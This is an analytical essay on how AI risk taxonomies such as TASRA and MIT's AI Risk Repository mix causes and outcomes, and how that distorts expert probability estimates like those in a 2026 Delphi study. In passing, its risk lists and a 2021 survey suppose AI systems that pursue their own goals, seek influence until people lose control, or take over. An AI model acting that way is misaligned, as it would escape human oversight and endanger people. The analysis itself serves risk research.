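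For the idea behind this type they cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, who argue that analysts pay too much attention to misuse and accidents. Both direct attention to the last step before the harm and to one person or system whose behaviour could have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a structural perspective, which covers how technology changes people's incentives and how incentives shape technology. One of their examples is the European railways before the First World War. The railways worked as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which may have helped to start the war. (Historians still debate this.)

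Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents. Their other main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed someone in 2018. It had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Under TASRA's first question, Uber is a unified creator, so the crash could not count as diffusion of responsibility, a structural category limited to cases in which nobody in particular is accountable. The classification would therefore not record the competitive pressure.

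The diffuse responsibility category may also be too broad. Critch's 2021 post includes a "flash war" that starts much like the automated war in the *Overview* and kills everyone. The two countries built their retaliation systems on purpose, but no single group created them, so a strict reader would assign the war to diffuse responsibility at the first question and never consider state weaponization. Critch wrote that such a war could also be called an accident, and that the two labels suggest complementary ways to prevent it.

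Critch and Russell give the 2010 Flash Crash as a real example, because the trading algorithms came from many companies. But responsibility was not entirely diffuse. According to the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2016), the British trader Navinder Singh Sarao admitted manipulating a major stock index future on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. He agreed to more than $38 million in penalties and pleaded guilty to related criminal charges. His admission does not establish that he caused the crash, which also depended on how the algorithms reacted. The case does show that a harm can have one identifiable wrongdoer and still come from the behaviour of many systems. The answer to the first question then depends on how much of the blame someone must bear to be "primarily accountable".

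*TASRA* treats a company as unified, but according to *No One to Blame* (2026), responsibility can also be diffuse within a company, when teams and levels of management share a task so widely that nobody is answerable for the result. AI agents that create further agents make this worse because the chain of responsibility keeps changing. An accident at such a company would count as "worse than expected" in *TASRA*'s tree, even though an investigator might find nobody to hold to account.

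"Diffusion of responsibility" can refer to a mechanism as well as a category. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes it as a process in which developers expect that nobody will go to prison for what an AI system decides, authorities struggle to fine companies, and the penalties that used to make people careful become less effective. Critch and Russell use the phrase mainly for a situation in which no one is uniquely accountable, but they add that harm may sometimes occur because responsibility is absent. The process can also make any of the other types of risk in their taxonomy more likely.

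### Harms that change type

The tree gives a single answer only if it is clear who the creators are and when to ask about their intentions. Criminal weaponization shows how the creators can be unclear. The company that programmed the delivery drones in the table meant no harm, and Critch and Russell list the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under "bigger than expected". So the drones belong under criminal weaponization only if the person who modified them counts as a creator. Likewise, the *Overview*'s bioterrorism story belongs there only if the extremists who use a start-up's leaked model count as creators.

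The order of the questions also affects how a case is classified. Suppose a criminal writes a program to attack one company and it spreads around the world. The criminal intended harm but expected no major impact on society, so the case is classified as "bigger than expected" at the second question, before the question of intent comes up.

A harm's category can also change as its makers' expectations change. The makers of the email assistant did not know that it would make people distrust each other. If some of them noticed after a year and the company carried on because the product was profitable, the harm would move from "worse than expected" to willful indifference, even though the software and its victims were the same. Critch and Russell's story about indifference starts similarly. A company's automated testing finds that it gains users when they cause problems for each other, and some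 employees complain, but it never seems to be a convenient time to change a profitable strategy.

According to TASRA, all the harms in the earlier types become more likely if creators do not care about the moral consequences. Willful indifference is therefore both a type and a cause of other types. An indifferent company is less likely to test for unexpected effects or fix them, and a market full of such companies would be more likely to produce something like the Production Web. The top level of the scheme still follows one rule, but the effect of willful indifference on other types matters when adding up the likelihoods of all six.

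Critch's later account of the Production Web scenario moves it closer to indifference. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he expects 1–10% of people to willingly tolerate an economy that no longer needs humans, and to gain power from it until they die too. This is a personal impression, based partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, some of whom told him that humanity probably does not deserve to survive. The scenario would stay under diffusion of responsibility because it still has no single creator, but some of those involved would now foresee the harm and accept it. In comments on the post, Critch says that if people lose control of an AI system and the automated economy then kills the survivors, he counts the extinction as loss of control, because that was the main cause.

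Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, start instead from a single outcome, omnicide, which is the killing of all or almost all humans. They note that *TASRA* does not explicitly consider it. They classify omnicides by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. They acknowledge that the resulting five categories can overlap and suggest using the first one that fits. An intention to kill some people is enough to make an omnicide intentional, so if automated drones escalate a war out of control and nearly everyone dies, it is intentional omnicide by states. Under *TASRA*'s first question, the same war could be classified as diffusion of responsibility.

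Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy also covers less because it fixes the end state. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates, partly because killing is more abrupt and so more urgent to prevent. Their tree would also exclude enfeeblement without any deaths, which *TASRA* would count as a societal-scale harm.

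## What happened when MIT merged dozens of taxonomies into one list?

In August 2024 a team led by Peter Slattery of the research group MIT FutureTech combined 43 published classifications of AI risk into one database. They included the *Overview*, TASRA and the eight-item list of 2022. This first version of *The AI risk repository* had 777 risks. By December 2025, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), it had over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks. The version published in the journal Patterns in March 2026 has 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

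A "risk" in this database is a category or subcategory from a published framework. The same danger can therefore appear many times in different words, and the database could include anything listed as a risk in a framework, whether it was a cause or a consequence.

### How the team collected the risks

The team searched an index of academic papers and seven preprint servers in April 2024. A document had to mention AI, a word such as "framework" or "review", and "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 articles. Software that learned from the team's early decisions ranked the most promising articles first, and the team stopped after screening 7,945. They read 91 in full and kept 43.

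The MIT researchers left out documents that covered only one sector, country or kind of risk. They also left out documents that discussed the consequences of AI without naming specific risks, and documents that discussed only the sources of risk in the abstract. They added the rule about sources after registering their research plan. So they tried to keep out pure lists of outcomes and pure lists of causes, but the rules applied to whole documents, and many of those that passed contained both outcomes and causes.

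The team copied each risk into a spreadsheet in its authors' own words and classified it as presented, without guessing what they meant. The team defined an AI risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI. In the first version, they left 43 of the 777 entries out of the classification because they did not fit this definition. Only three of the source documents had explicitly defined risk, each differently. One was Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper, with its notional equation.

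One person extracted each risk and one person classified it, with discussion where needed. Two people screening articles agreed on 21 of 23 titles and abstracts. The team reports no similar agreement check for the classification, so it's hard to know how often a second reader would have classified a risk differently.

### Why there are two schemes

Slattery's team had hoped for a single classification but found that their sources contained two kinds, which they call high-level and mid-level. High-level frameworks, such as TASRA, cover how, when or why a risk emerges. Mid-level frameworks cover specific hazards and harms, such as biased decisions or leaks of personal data, and mostly leave out causes.

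The two kinds of category did not fit together. One of the team's examples is "diffusion of responsibility", which does not correspond to any narrower category such as "misuse" or "noisy training data". A company might train a system on noisy data whether or not anyone is accountable for it, and a failure of accountability can lead to many harms unrelated to training data.

They therefore built two schemes and applied both to the same entries. Their method was to pick the published taxonomy that fitted best, try to classify a sample of risks with it, change whatever did not work and try again. For the causal scheme they started from Yampolskiy's pathways to dangerous AI. After three rounds of changes, it asked three questions about each risk:

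- *Entity*: does a decision or action by a human cause the risk, or one by an AI system?
- *Intent*: is the risk an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal?
- *Timing*: does the risk occur before or after deployment?

Each question also has the answer "other". In the 2026 version, the sources attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and the remaining 20% are classed as "other". Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%, and 62% of risks arise after deployment.

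This scheme has no specific category for a race between companies or for diffusion of responsibility, even though the latter helped show why a causal scheme was needed. An early draft had a code for environmental causes, but a later revision reduced each question to two main answers and "other". "Other" now covers both risks with a different cause and risks whose cause is unclear, so a structural risk may be grouped with one that was just described vaguely.

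### How competition became a kind of harm

The team started its domain scheme with a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. That taxonomy had six areas and 20 kinds of risk, but did not include competition or weak regulation. One team member used it to classify 100 risks, then looked for themes among those that did not fit. Two of these themes became new categories, "race dynamics and competitive pressure" and "governance failure".

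The team put both in the area for environmental and socioeconomic harms, alongside inequality and environmental damage, which placed drivers at the same level as outcomes. This happened because the new headings came from whatever was left over, and the method did not require neighbouring headings to be the same kind of thing.

Another heading lost its mechanism during the revisions. The draft heading, "Delegating essential decisions to AI, causing loss of skills, autonomy, or meaning", gave both a mechanism and its outcome. The final heading, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", gives only the outcome, although the definition still begins with delegation.

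The finished scheme had 23 subdomains in seven domains. The team later added a 24th, multi-agent risks, for AI systems that are safe individually but dangerous together. In one example, driving models learned either American or Indian conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles. All were meant to clear a path, but together they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios.

The table shows all 24 subdomains, using the same terms as for the earlier lists. "End state" here includes smaller harms, such as a leaked medical record, as well as conditions of the whole world. The percentages come from the 2026 version.

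| Subdomain | Label | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | End state | 6% | 63% |
| Exposure to toxic content | Mechanism | 8% | 33% |
| Unequal performance across groups | Mechanism | 1% | 16% |
| Compromise of privacy | End state | 5% | 56% |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Driver and mechanism | 7% | 34% |
| False or misleading information | Mechanism | 3% | 37% |
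| Polluted information and loss of consensus reality | Mechanism and end state | 1% | 16% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Mechanism | 6% | 51% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Mechanism and end state | 5% | 60% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Mechanism | 5% | 37% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Mechanism | 4% | 33% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | End state | 3% | 34% |
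| Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | End state | 4% | 41% |
| Increased inequality and worse jobs | End state | 4% | 44% |
| Devaluation of human effort | End state | 2% | 32% |
| Competitive dynamics | Driver | 1% | 21% |
| Governance failure | Driver | 4% | 27% |
| Environmental harm | End state | 4% | 38% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Mechanism | 7% | 49% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Driver | 5% | 26% |
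| Lack of capability or robustness | Driver | 8% | 56% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | Driver | 3% | 30% |
| AI welfare and rights | End state | <1% | 3% |
| Multi-agent risks | Mechanism | 3% | 7% |

By these labels the list has eight end states, eight mechanisms, five drivers and three entries that combine two kinds. Some labels are debatable, since unequal performance could be a harm in itself and power centralization makes further abuses easier. But no reasonable relabelling would make all 24 the same kind of thing. Competitive dynamics is the clearest driver, because its definition describes a race that increases the risk that developers "release unsafe and error-prone systems". Such systems already have their own subdomain, lack of capability or robustness.

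The longer descriptions of the subdomains connect several other entries. Companies may hand control to AI systems to stay competitive, which links competitive dynamics to loss of human agency. Opaque AI systems can make it impossible to hold anyone accountable, which links lack of transparency to governance failure. Without legal pressure to take safety seriously, developers may release badly designed systems, which links governance failure to lack of robustness. Together these links describe much of a compound slow failure, but the database stores the subdomains as separate entries and doesn't record the links between them.

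### What the coverage figures measure

The shares in the table show how often researchers mention each item. The team presents the database as a catalogue and does not argue that any risk is more important than another.

Competitive dynamics is one of the less covered subdomains. The share of documents that mention it rose from 12% in 2024 to 21% in 2026, but it still accounts for only about 1% of the risks. Over the same period, coverage of loss of human agency rose from 27% to 34% of documents, power centralization from 37% to 41%, and lack of transparency from 27% to 30%. Governance failure fell from 32% to 27%. The team added 31 documents in that time, so these shifts may come from the new documents rather than from anyone changing their mind. No document covers all 24 subdomains, and the median document covers eight.

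A category's share of the entries depends partly on how finely each source divides its subject. Multi-agent risks account for 3% of the entries but appear in only 7% of the documents, because a few documents split them into many parts. Competitive dynamics appears in three times as many documents but has fewer entries. A category's share of the documents avoids this problem, but related documents count separately. For example, the database includes the versions of their taxonomy that Weidinger and colleagues published in 2021, 2022 and 2023, although the MIT team calls many of the risks in them near-identical.

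The level at which a paper lists a risk also affects the count. The team recorded the eight-item list of 2022, which has enfeeblement as an item, as covering loss of human agency. They did not record the *Overview* as covering it, although its seven-step argument about enfeeblement is much longer. This is probably because the team extracted categories and subcategories, and enfeeblement has no heading of its own in the *Overview*. A reader who filtered the database by loss of agency would find the short list but miss the fuller explanation.

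TASRA also lost its organising principle. The MIT team filed TASRA's six types under four subdomains. The subdomain descriptions cite TASRA for terrorism under weapons and mass harm, for profit-focused developers who cause pollution or misinformation under competitive dynamics, and for laboratory leaks and addictive products under lack of robustness. Diffusion of responsibility probably went under the fourth, governance failure. This changes the meaning of both structural and deliberate types. Willful indifference becomes a matter of competition, although a monopoly can be indifferent too, and harm without a responsible creator becomes a failure by regulators.

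### Do humans or AI systems cause the loss of agency?

The team also combined the two schemes to see which causes the sources give for each subdomain. The sources attributed loss of human agency and governance failure sometimes to humans and sometimes to AI systems.

For loss of agency, the inconsistency comes from the definition, which covers both people who delegate key decisions and AI systems whose decisions reduce human control. Both could describe the same process. When a bank lets software decide on loans, the bank has delegated the decision, and a customer who cannot appeal has lost control to the software. Governance failure looks like a human failing because people write and enforce the rules, but an author may present the AI system as the cause by stressing one of the team's explanations, that AI systems make decisions nobody can trace.

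Some of the inconsistency is probably only wording. The team classified risks as their authors phrased them, so a risk described with "the model generates" counts as caused by AI. The team warns that authors who write this way about bias may well hold the developers responsible. The entity figures therefore measure how researchers describe risks, and the drop in the share they attribute to AI, from 51% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, reflects a change in the collected descriptions.

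### The criticism and the defence

In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (October 2024), Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues at the AI Standards Lab argue that the repository's two schemes are "not cleanly separated by cause and effect". Their example is the domain "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which could equally well be a set of causes.

Gipiškis and colleagues define harm as a negative event or social development that involves damage or loss to people, property or the environment. They use "risk source" much as ISO 31000 does, so a source always comes before the harm. The criticism is correct by these definitions, though competitive dynamics and governance failure would have been even better examples, because the MIT team puts them in a domain it calls harms. Gipiškis and colleagues propose separate schemes for harms and risk sources.

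The repository's design is defensible. The team set out to record what researchers had written, and sorting every entry by its final outcome would have required them to decide where each risk leads. "Lack of transparency", for example, could lead to an unfair loan decision, a failed audit or a military accident, and the entry's author may not have said which. Choosing one would have meant adding their own interpretation, which their rules were meant to prevent. They describe the domains as "hazards and harms", so they did not promise a list of outcomes only, and they acknowledge that the domains overlap. When an entry fits several, they put it in the most relevant one.

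Users can also apply the two schemes together, for example to find only the intentional privacy risks. This helps with many questions, but it does not separate drivers from end states, because the causal scheme gives every entry a cause, including entries that are themselves causes. A user can look up whether humans or AI systems cause competitive dynamics, but not which other risks those dynamics cause. The team acknowledges that the database does not cover how risks interact. It also does not distinguish "instrumental" risks, such as a poorly trained system, from "terminal" ones, in which AI causes harm.

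The defence is weaker for the 2026 version. MIT's summary of *The AI risk repository* says that the domain scheme classifies risks "by their effects". That is true of environmental harm and inequality, but the same domain includes competitive dynamics, which is not an effect. Anyone relying on the summary would expect only outcomes, but at least five entries are something else.

Gipiškis and colleagues do not consider the matter decisive. They sorted their own catalogue by theme, wrote that such a list has no obvious best arrangement, and considered completeness more important than organisation. The MIT team later added the catalogue to the database, where it covers 20 of the 24 subdomains, more than any other document. A mixed list works well for finding overlooked risks, which is what both groups mainly wanted to do.

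### Confusion between risk, hazard and harm

Other critics think that loose terminology does practical damage. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, an opinion article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, report that researchers and companies regularly confuse the two words. Charlie Pownall is the founder of AIAAIC, a project that collects cases of harm from AI and algorithms. The article gives four examples:

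- A Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm.
- TASRA includes security breaches among harms, although a breach may only lead to harm.
- A Google DeepMind paper on language models uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably.
- The International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts wrote for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, describes AIAAIC's own taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards.

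The Microsoft example is the closest to the problem of mixed lists. A missing fail-safe is a vulnerability, like the idle scrubber at Bhopal, and calling it a harm puts it on the same level as the injuries a fail-safe is meant to prevent. The TASRA example is less clear, because a stolen medical file can harm a patient even if nobody uses it.

But Pownall and Kanayama distinguish risks from harms mostly by time. They describe risks as negative impacts that will occur and harms as damage that has already occurred, whereas most definitions treat a risk as something that may or may not happen. Sorting by time also leaves no place for drivers such as a race between AI companies, which can be happening now without being either a future impact or damage already done. And a taxonomy of harms can usefully include kinds of damage that nobody has suffered yet.

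They argue that the confusion may lead to misguided legislation and to companies neglecting the harms their products already cause. In their view, some companies prefer to talk about risk because it sounds speculative. Their examples show that the confusion exists, but they infer its consequences, without citing a law that went wrong because of a mislabelled category or comparing companies that use the terms well with companies that use them badly.

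### What others have built on the subdomains

The subdomains are now used beyond the original database. According to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), the MIT researchers and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, have mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of AI risks. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a tool that shows each subdomain's risks, incidents and governance documents side by side.

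These comparisons work best when the headings are the same kind of thing. An incident is an event in which something went wrong, so a case of fraud fits easily under fraud. But if a company rushed out a faulty product to beat a competitor, whoever files the case would probably put it under the fault or the injury. Competitive dynamics could then seem to have few incidents even if it contributed to many. This is an inference from the headings, and showing how often it happens would require a study of individual cases. Expert probability ratings raise the same difficulty, because experts rated the 24 subdomains one by one.

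## What does a mixed list do to estimates of likelihood?

When a list gives a probability for each risk, people may be tempted to add up the probabilities. Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick explain how to do this in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They describe risk as a table in which each row gives something that could happen, its probability and the damage it would do. They order the rows by damage and add the probabilities from the worst row down to a given row, which gives the chance of damage at least as bad as that row's.

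Adding the probabilities of the rows gives the right total only if no two rows cover the same event. The chance of rolling a five or a six with a die is 1/6 + 1/6, because a die cannot show both. The chance of rolling an even number or a six is 1/2, not 1/2 + 1/6, because six is an even number.

A driver and an end state can overlap in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI race is 90% likely. Suppose also that people permanently lose control of AI with a probability of 12% if there is a race and 4% if there is not. The total probability of losing control is then:

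0.90 × 12% + 0.10 × 4% = 10.8% + 0.4% = 11.2%

Without a race, the likelihood of loss of control would be 4% instead of 11.2%, so the race contributes 7.2 points. Listing "AI race, 7.2%" and "loss of control, 11.2%" as separate risks and adding them gives 18.4%, which counts the 7.2 points twice.

Adding the probability of the race itself would give 101.2%, which is obviously wrong. The double counting is harder to see when an expert estimates how likely a catastrophe "from" the race is, because that question has several reasonable answers.

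| What the expert counts under "AI race" | Score for the race | Total after adding loss of control (11.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every loss of control that happens during a race | 10.8% | 22.0% |
| Only the extra risk that the race brings | 7.2% | 18.4% |
| Only harm that no other entry covers | 0% | 11.2% |

The total can also come out too low. If one expert gives "AI race" 0% because "loss of control" covers it, and another leaves race-driven cases out of "loss of control" because "AI race" covers them, the entries add up to 4%, about a third of the true figure. This can easily happen when different people score different entries.

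### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports expert probabilities for MIT's list of 24 subdomains, which mixes drivers, mechanisms and end states. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, took part in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. They gave their first ratings in September 2025 and updated them in October and November. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them.

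Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 68 for competitive dynamics. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, according to how bad they expected it to be over the next five years. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
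|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

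The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to mitigate them. Saeri and colleagues described both scenarios briefly and acknowledged that experts may have imagined different policies.

These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. The labels are the ones used for MIT's list earlier.

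| Risk | Label | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Driver | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Driver | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Mechanism and end state | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | End state | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
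| False information | Mechanism | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The top five therefore include drivers, mechanisms and end states. Their order means little, since the averages differ by only 0.05 and the intervals for catastrophe overlap.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. None fell below 5%. The experts also judged users and the public most vulnerable to these risks, and developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies most responsible for dealing with them.

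Governance failure, loss of human agency and multi-agent risks are not in the top five. Saeri and colleagues give a single range of 14–17% for competitive dynamics and governance failure, which puts governance failure, the lower of the two, at about 14%. With mitigations, all three risks lie between 5% and 10%. One expert gave loss of human agency a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 5% with mitigations, explaining that cheap measures seldom address gradual disempowerment or value lock-in.

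### What the experts counted

Saeri and colleagues published a selection of the experts' written reasons, in which some experts scored a driver by the harms it leads to. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it directly causes racing and unsafe deployment, which lead to dangerous AI systems. Adding this score to the scores for competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities would count some of the same disasters three times.

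Another expert raised their scores for competitive dynamics after reading others' comments, reasoning that quite severe scenarios "can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics". The expert's examples were companies that cut corners on safety, rush deployment, or proceed unwisely with self-improving AI. A Delphi study is supposed to clear up misunderstandings between rounds, but here the comments encouraged at least one person to count downstream harms under the driver.

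Other experts did the opposite. One gave lack of transparency a low score because risks further along the causal chain capture its effects better. Another called multi-agent risks "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. An expert choosing top concerns suspected that multi-agent risks could be a key mechanism behind loss of human agency, in which case the two entries would describe the same catastrophe. This expert's reasoning was that people might come to depend on a system of millions of interacting agents that they can neither understand nor switch off.

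These comments show that experts on the same panel used different rules, but not how many used each, because Saeri and colleagues picked three to five excerpts per risk, partly for clarity and variety. The different rules make the 16.6% score for competitive dynamics an average of answers to slightly different questions. Some experts probably counted every catastrophe in which a race plays a part, and others only those not covered by the other 23 entries.

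The instructions could not have settled this, because the published accounts of the list conflict. An appendix says that its makers designed the 24 categories to be mutually exclusive, and that the experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks. A footnote in the main text says that weapons and dangerous capabilities overlap in practice. For example, help with making a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Koessler and Schuett note that makers of risk classifications typically aim for mutually exclusive categories. MIT files each published risk under its most relevant category, but one future disaster could still fit two.

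The experts also named race pressure and first-mover advantages as conditions that enable the most severe risks, so competitive dynamics has its own score and probably also raises the scores of other entries. This makes it harder to interpret the fall in its score from 16.6% to 7% with mitigations, one of the largest in the study. The experts may think races are easier to slow than other risks are to reduce. One suggested that developers could form a mutual insurance company and police each other through it, but was less sure what would work between countries. If such measures slowed the race, the risks from dangerous capabilities and weapons should also fall, and the estimates for these did fall with mitigations, by about 10 and 9 points. It is unclear how much of those falls is due to a slower race, because the experts never estimated the other risks with and without one.

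### The chance of at least one catastrophe

The individual scores for the top five catastrophes are consistent with almost any probability that at least one of them happens.

The lowest possible figure is 21.5%, the score for dangerous capabilities. It would be correct if the other four catastrophes only ever happened along with that one. The highest is 89.9%, the sum of the five scores, which would be correct if no two could ever happen together. If the five were independent, so that one made the others neither more nor less likely, the chance of avoiding all of them would be:

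0.785 × 0.834 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.872 = 0.37

The chance of at least one would then be 63%.

Independence is a poor assumption here, because the same race or the same AI system could contribute to several of these disasters. If catastrophes tend to come together, the true figure is below 63%. It could in principle be higher, since some catastrophes exclude each other, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, but others do not. For example, a loss of $100 billion to cybercrime would not prevent a concentration of power.

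Overlap between entries affects the result too. If every weapons catastrophe is also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe, and a race causes harm only through the other entries, then the weapons and race entries add nothing to the chance of at least one catastrophe, whatever scores the experts gave them.

| Entries that count as separate risks | Sum of scores | Chance of at least one, if independent |
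|---|---|---|
| All five | 89.9% | 63% |
| Without weapons and cyberattacks | 68.9% | 53% |
| Without weapons or competitive dynamics | 52.3% | 44% |

Removing overlapping entries lowers the estimate by 19 points without changing any expert's opinion. For all 24 risks the sum loses any meaning as a probability. Eighteen scores of at least 10% and six of at least 5% come to at least 210%. (The sum still has a meaning, as the average number of entries under which the experts expect a catastrophe, at least 2.1 of the 24. A single bioweapon attack could account for two of them.)

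Saeri and colleagues write that the 18 scores of 10% or more do not imply a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they did not assess the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. In the study's press release, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers also warn against combining the figures into one, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

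But the press release also reports that Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, finds the breadth of risks above the threshold deeply concerning. Judging by breadth combines the risks informally, and the result depends on how the list divides them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary page for the study, opens with the same count of 18 out of 24. If the list merged weapons with dangerous capabilities, the count would probably be 17 out of 23. If it split cyberattacks from biological weapons, the count might rise.

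Thompson's concern does not depend on the count, because double counting can explain a high total but not a high score for a single entry. If the experts are right only about dangerous capabilities, there is still a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe within five years, and Saeri and colleagues say many risk-management frameworks would treat even 10% as intolerable.

### How reliable the scores are

Estimates for single entries have other problems too. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They also note that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study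 and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

Saeri and colleagues compare their panel's results with forecasting tournaments, whose estimates for 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%. The tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, so the difference does not show that the panel was wrong. Saeri and colleagues also say the panel's judgements are within about a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. This is weak reassurance, because 2% and 20% also differ by a factor of ten.

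The panel's threshold for catastrophe is also low in some cases. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion, which would count as a "catastrophe" even if society as a whole were flourishing. Another argued that AI-enabled fraud already costs more than $20 billion a year, enough to reach the threshold in five years. These losses are serious but much less severe than the several million deaths that Koessler and Schuett use as an example of catastrophe. It is therefore hard to compare an entry that reaches the threshold through financial losses with one that reaches it through deaths.

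Saeri and colleagues accept that their categories interact but "forced distinct labels" on them. They also think experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the threshold than a gradual social change doing so. Finer categories would have required more answers than people could reasonably give over three rounds.

### Splitting a category changes the estimate

How a list divides the possibilities can also change what people believe about them. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault Trees* (1978). They gave people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked what share of failures each reason accounts for. The full diagram had six named causes, such as a flat battery or a faulty ignition, and a seventh branch for all other problems. On average, people attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems".

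Another group received the diagram without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. People with the full diagram had given these three causes 39% in total. Since the missing causes belonged under "all other problems", that branch should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. People mostly spread the other 33 points among the causes they could still see. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what the diagram left out. In another experiment, people gave a cause a larger share when the diagram split it into two branches.

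In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argue that people start by dividing the probability evenly among the options they are given, then adjust too little for what they know. With four options the starting point is 25% each, and with ten it is 10%. They call the resulting bias partition dependence. In their experiments it was smaller for people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

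In the Delphi study, each of the 24 risks got its own 100 points, so a new entry takes nothing away from the others. In the car experiment, the total stayed at 100%, so a cause presented in two pieces gained at the expense of other causes. Splitting a risk in two in the Delphi study creates a second score while the first may hardly change, which makes the study more open to double counting than the car diagram was.

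The experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, so an even split would give each level 20%, including "catastrophic". If Fox and Clemen are right, experts who think a catastrophe very unlikely will tend to give it a probability too close to 20%. The scores for the top five range from 12.8% to 21.5%, which could reflect either this bias or sincere worry. Nobody has tested which explanation is right. Researchers could do so by giving half of a new panel a scale that merges several of the levels below "catastrophic" and checking whether that half scores catastrophe higher than the other half does.

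When people have a fixed number of votes, splitting a subject can instead lower its rank. All 272 experts on the panel saw every risk and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%. Deliberate disinformation and surveillance received 22.1%, and the loss of a shared reality through personalised misinformation received 21.6%. A single entry combining these last two would have come first unless more than three quarters of the people who chose one had also chosen the other.

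### A survey from 2021

An earlier survey avoided some of the double counting by asking how a catastrophe would come about if there was one. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 answers. The researchers had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and estimate the probability of several explanations. These were:

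- a single superintelligent system that takes over;
- many AI systems that seek influence until people lose control;
- a gradual loss of control as AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want;
- a war that AI makes worse;
- deliberate misuse;
- some other scenario.

This design lists only ways to reach the end state, so it avoids adding the likelihood of the end state to the likelihoods of its causes. The scenarios can still overlap. For example, a war might begin because somebody misused an AI system. The survey also has no entry for a race between developers, which could contribute to any of the scenarios.

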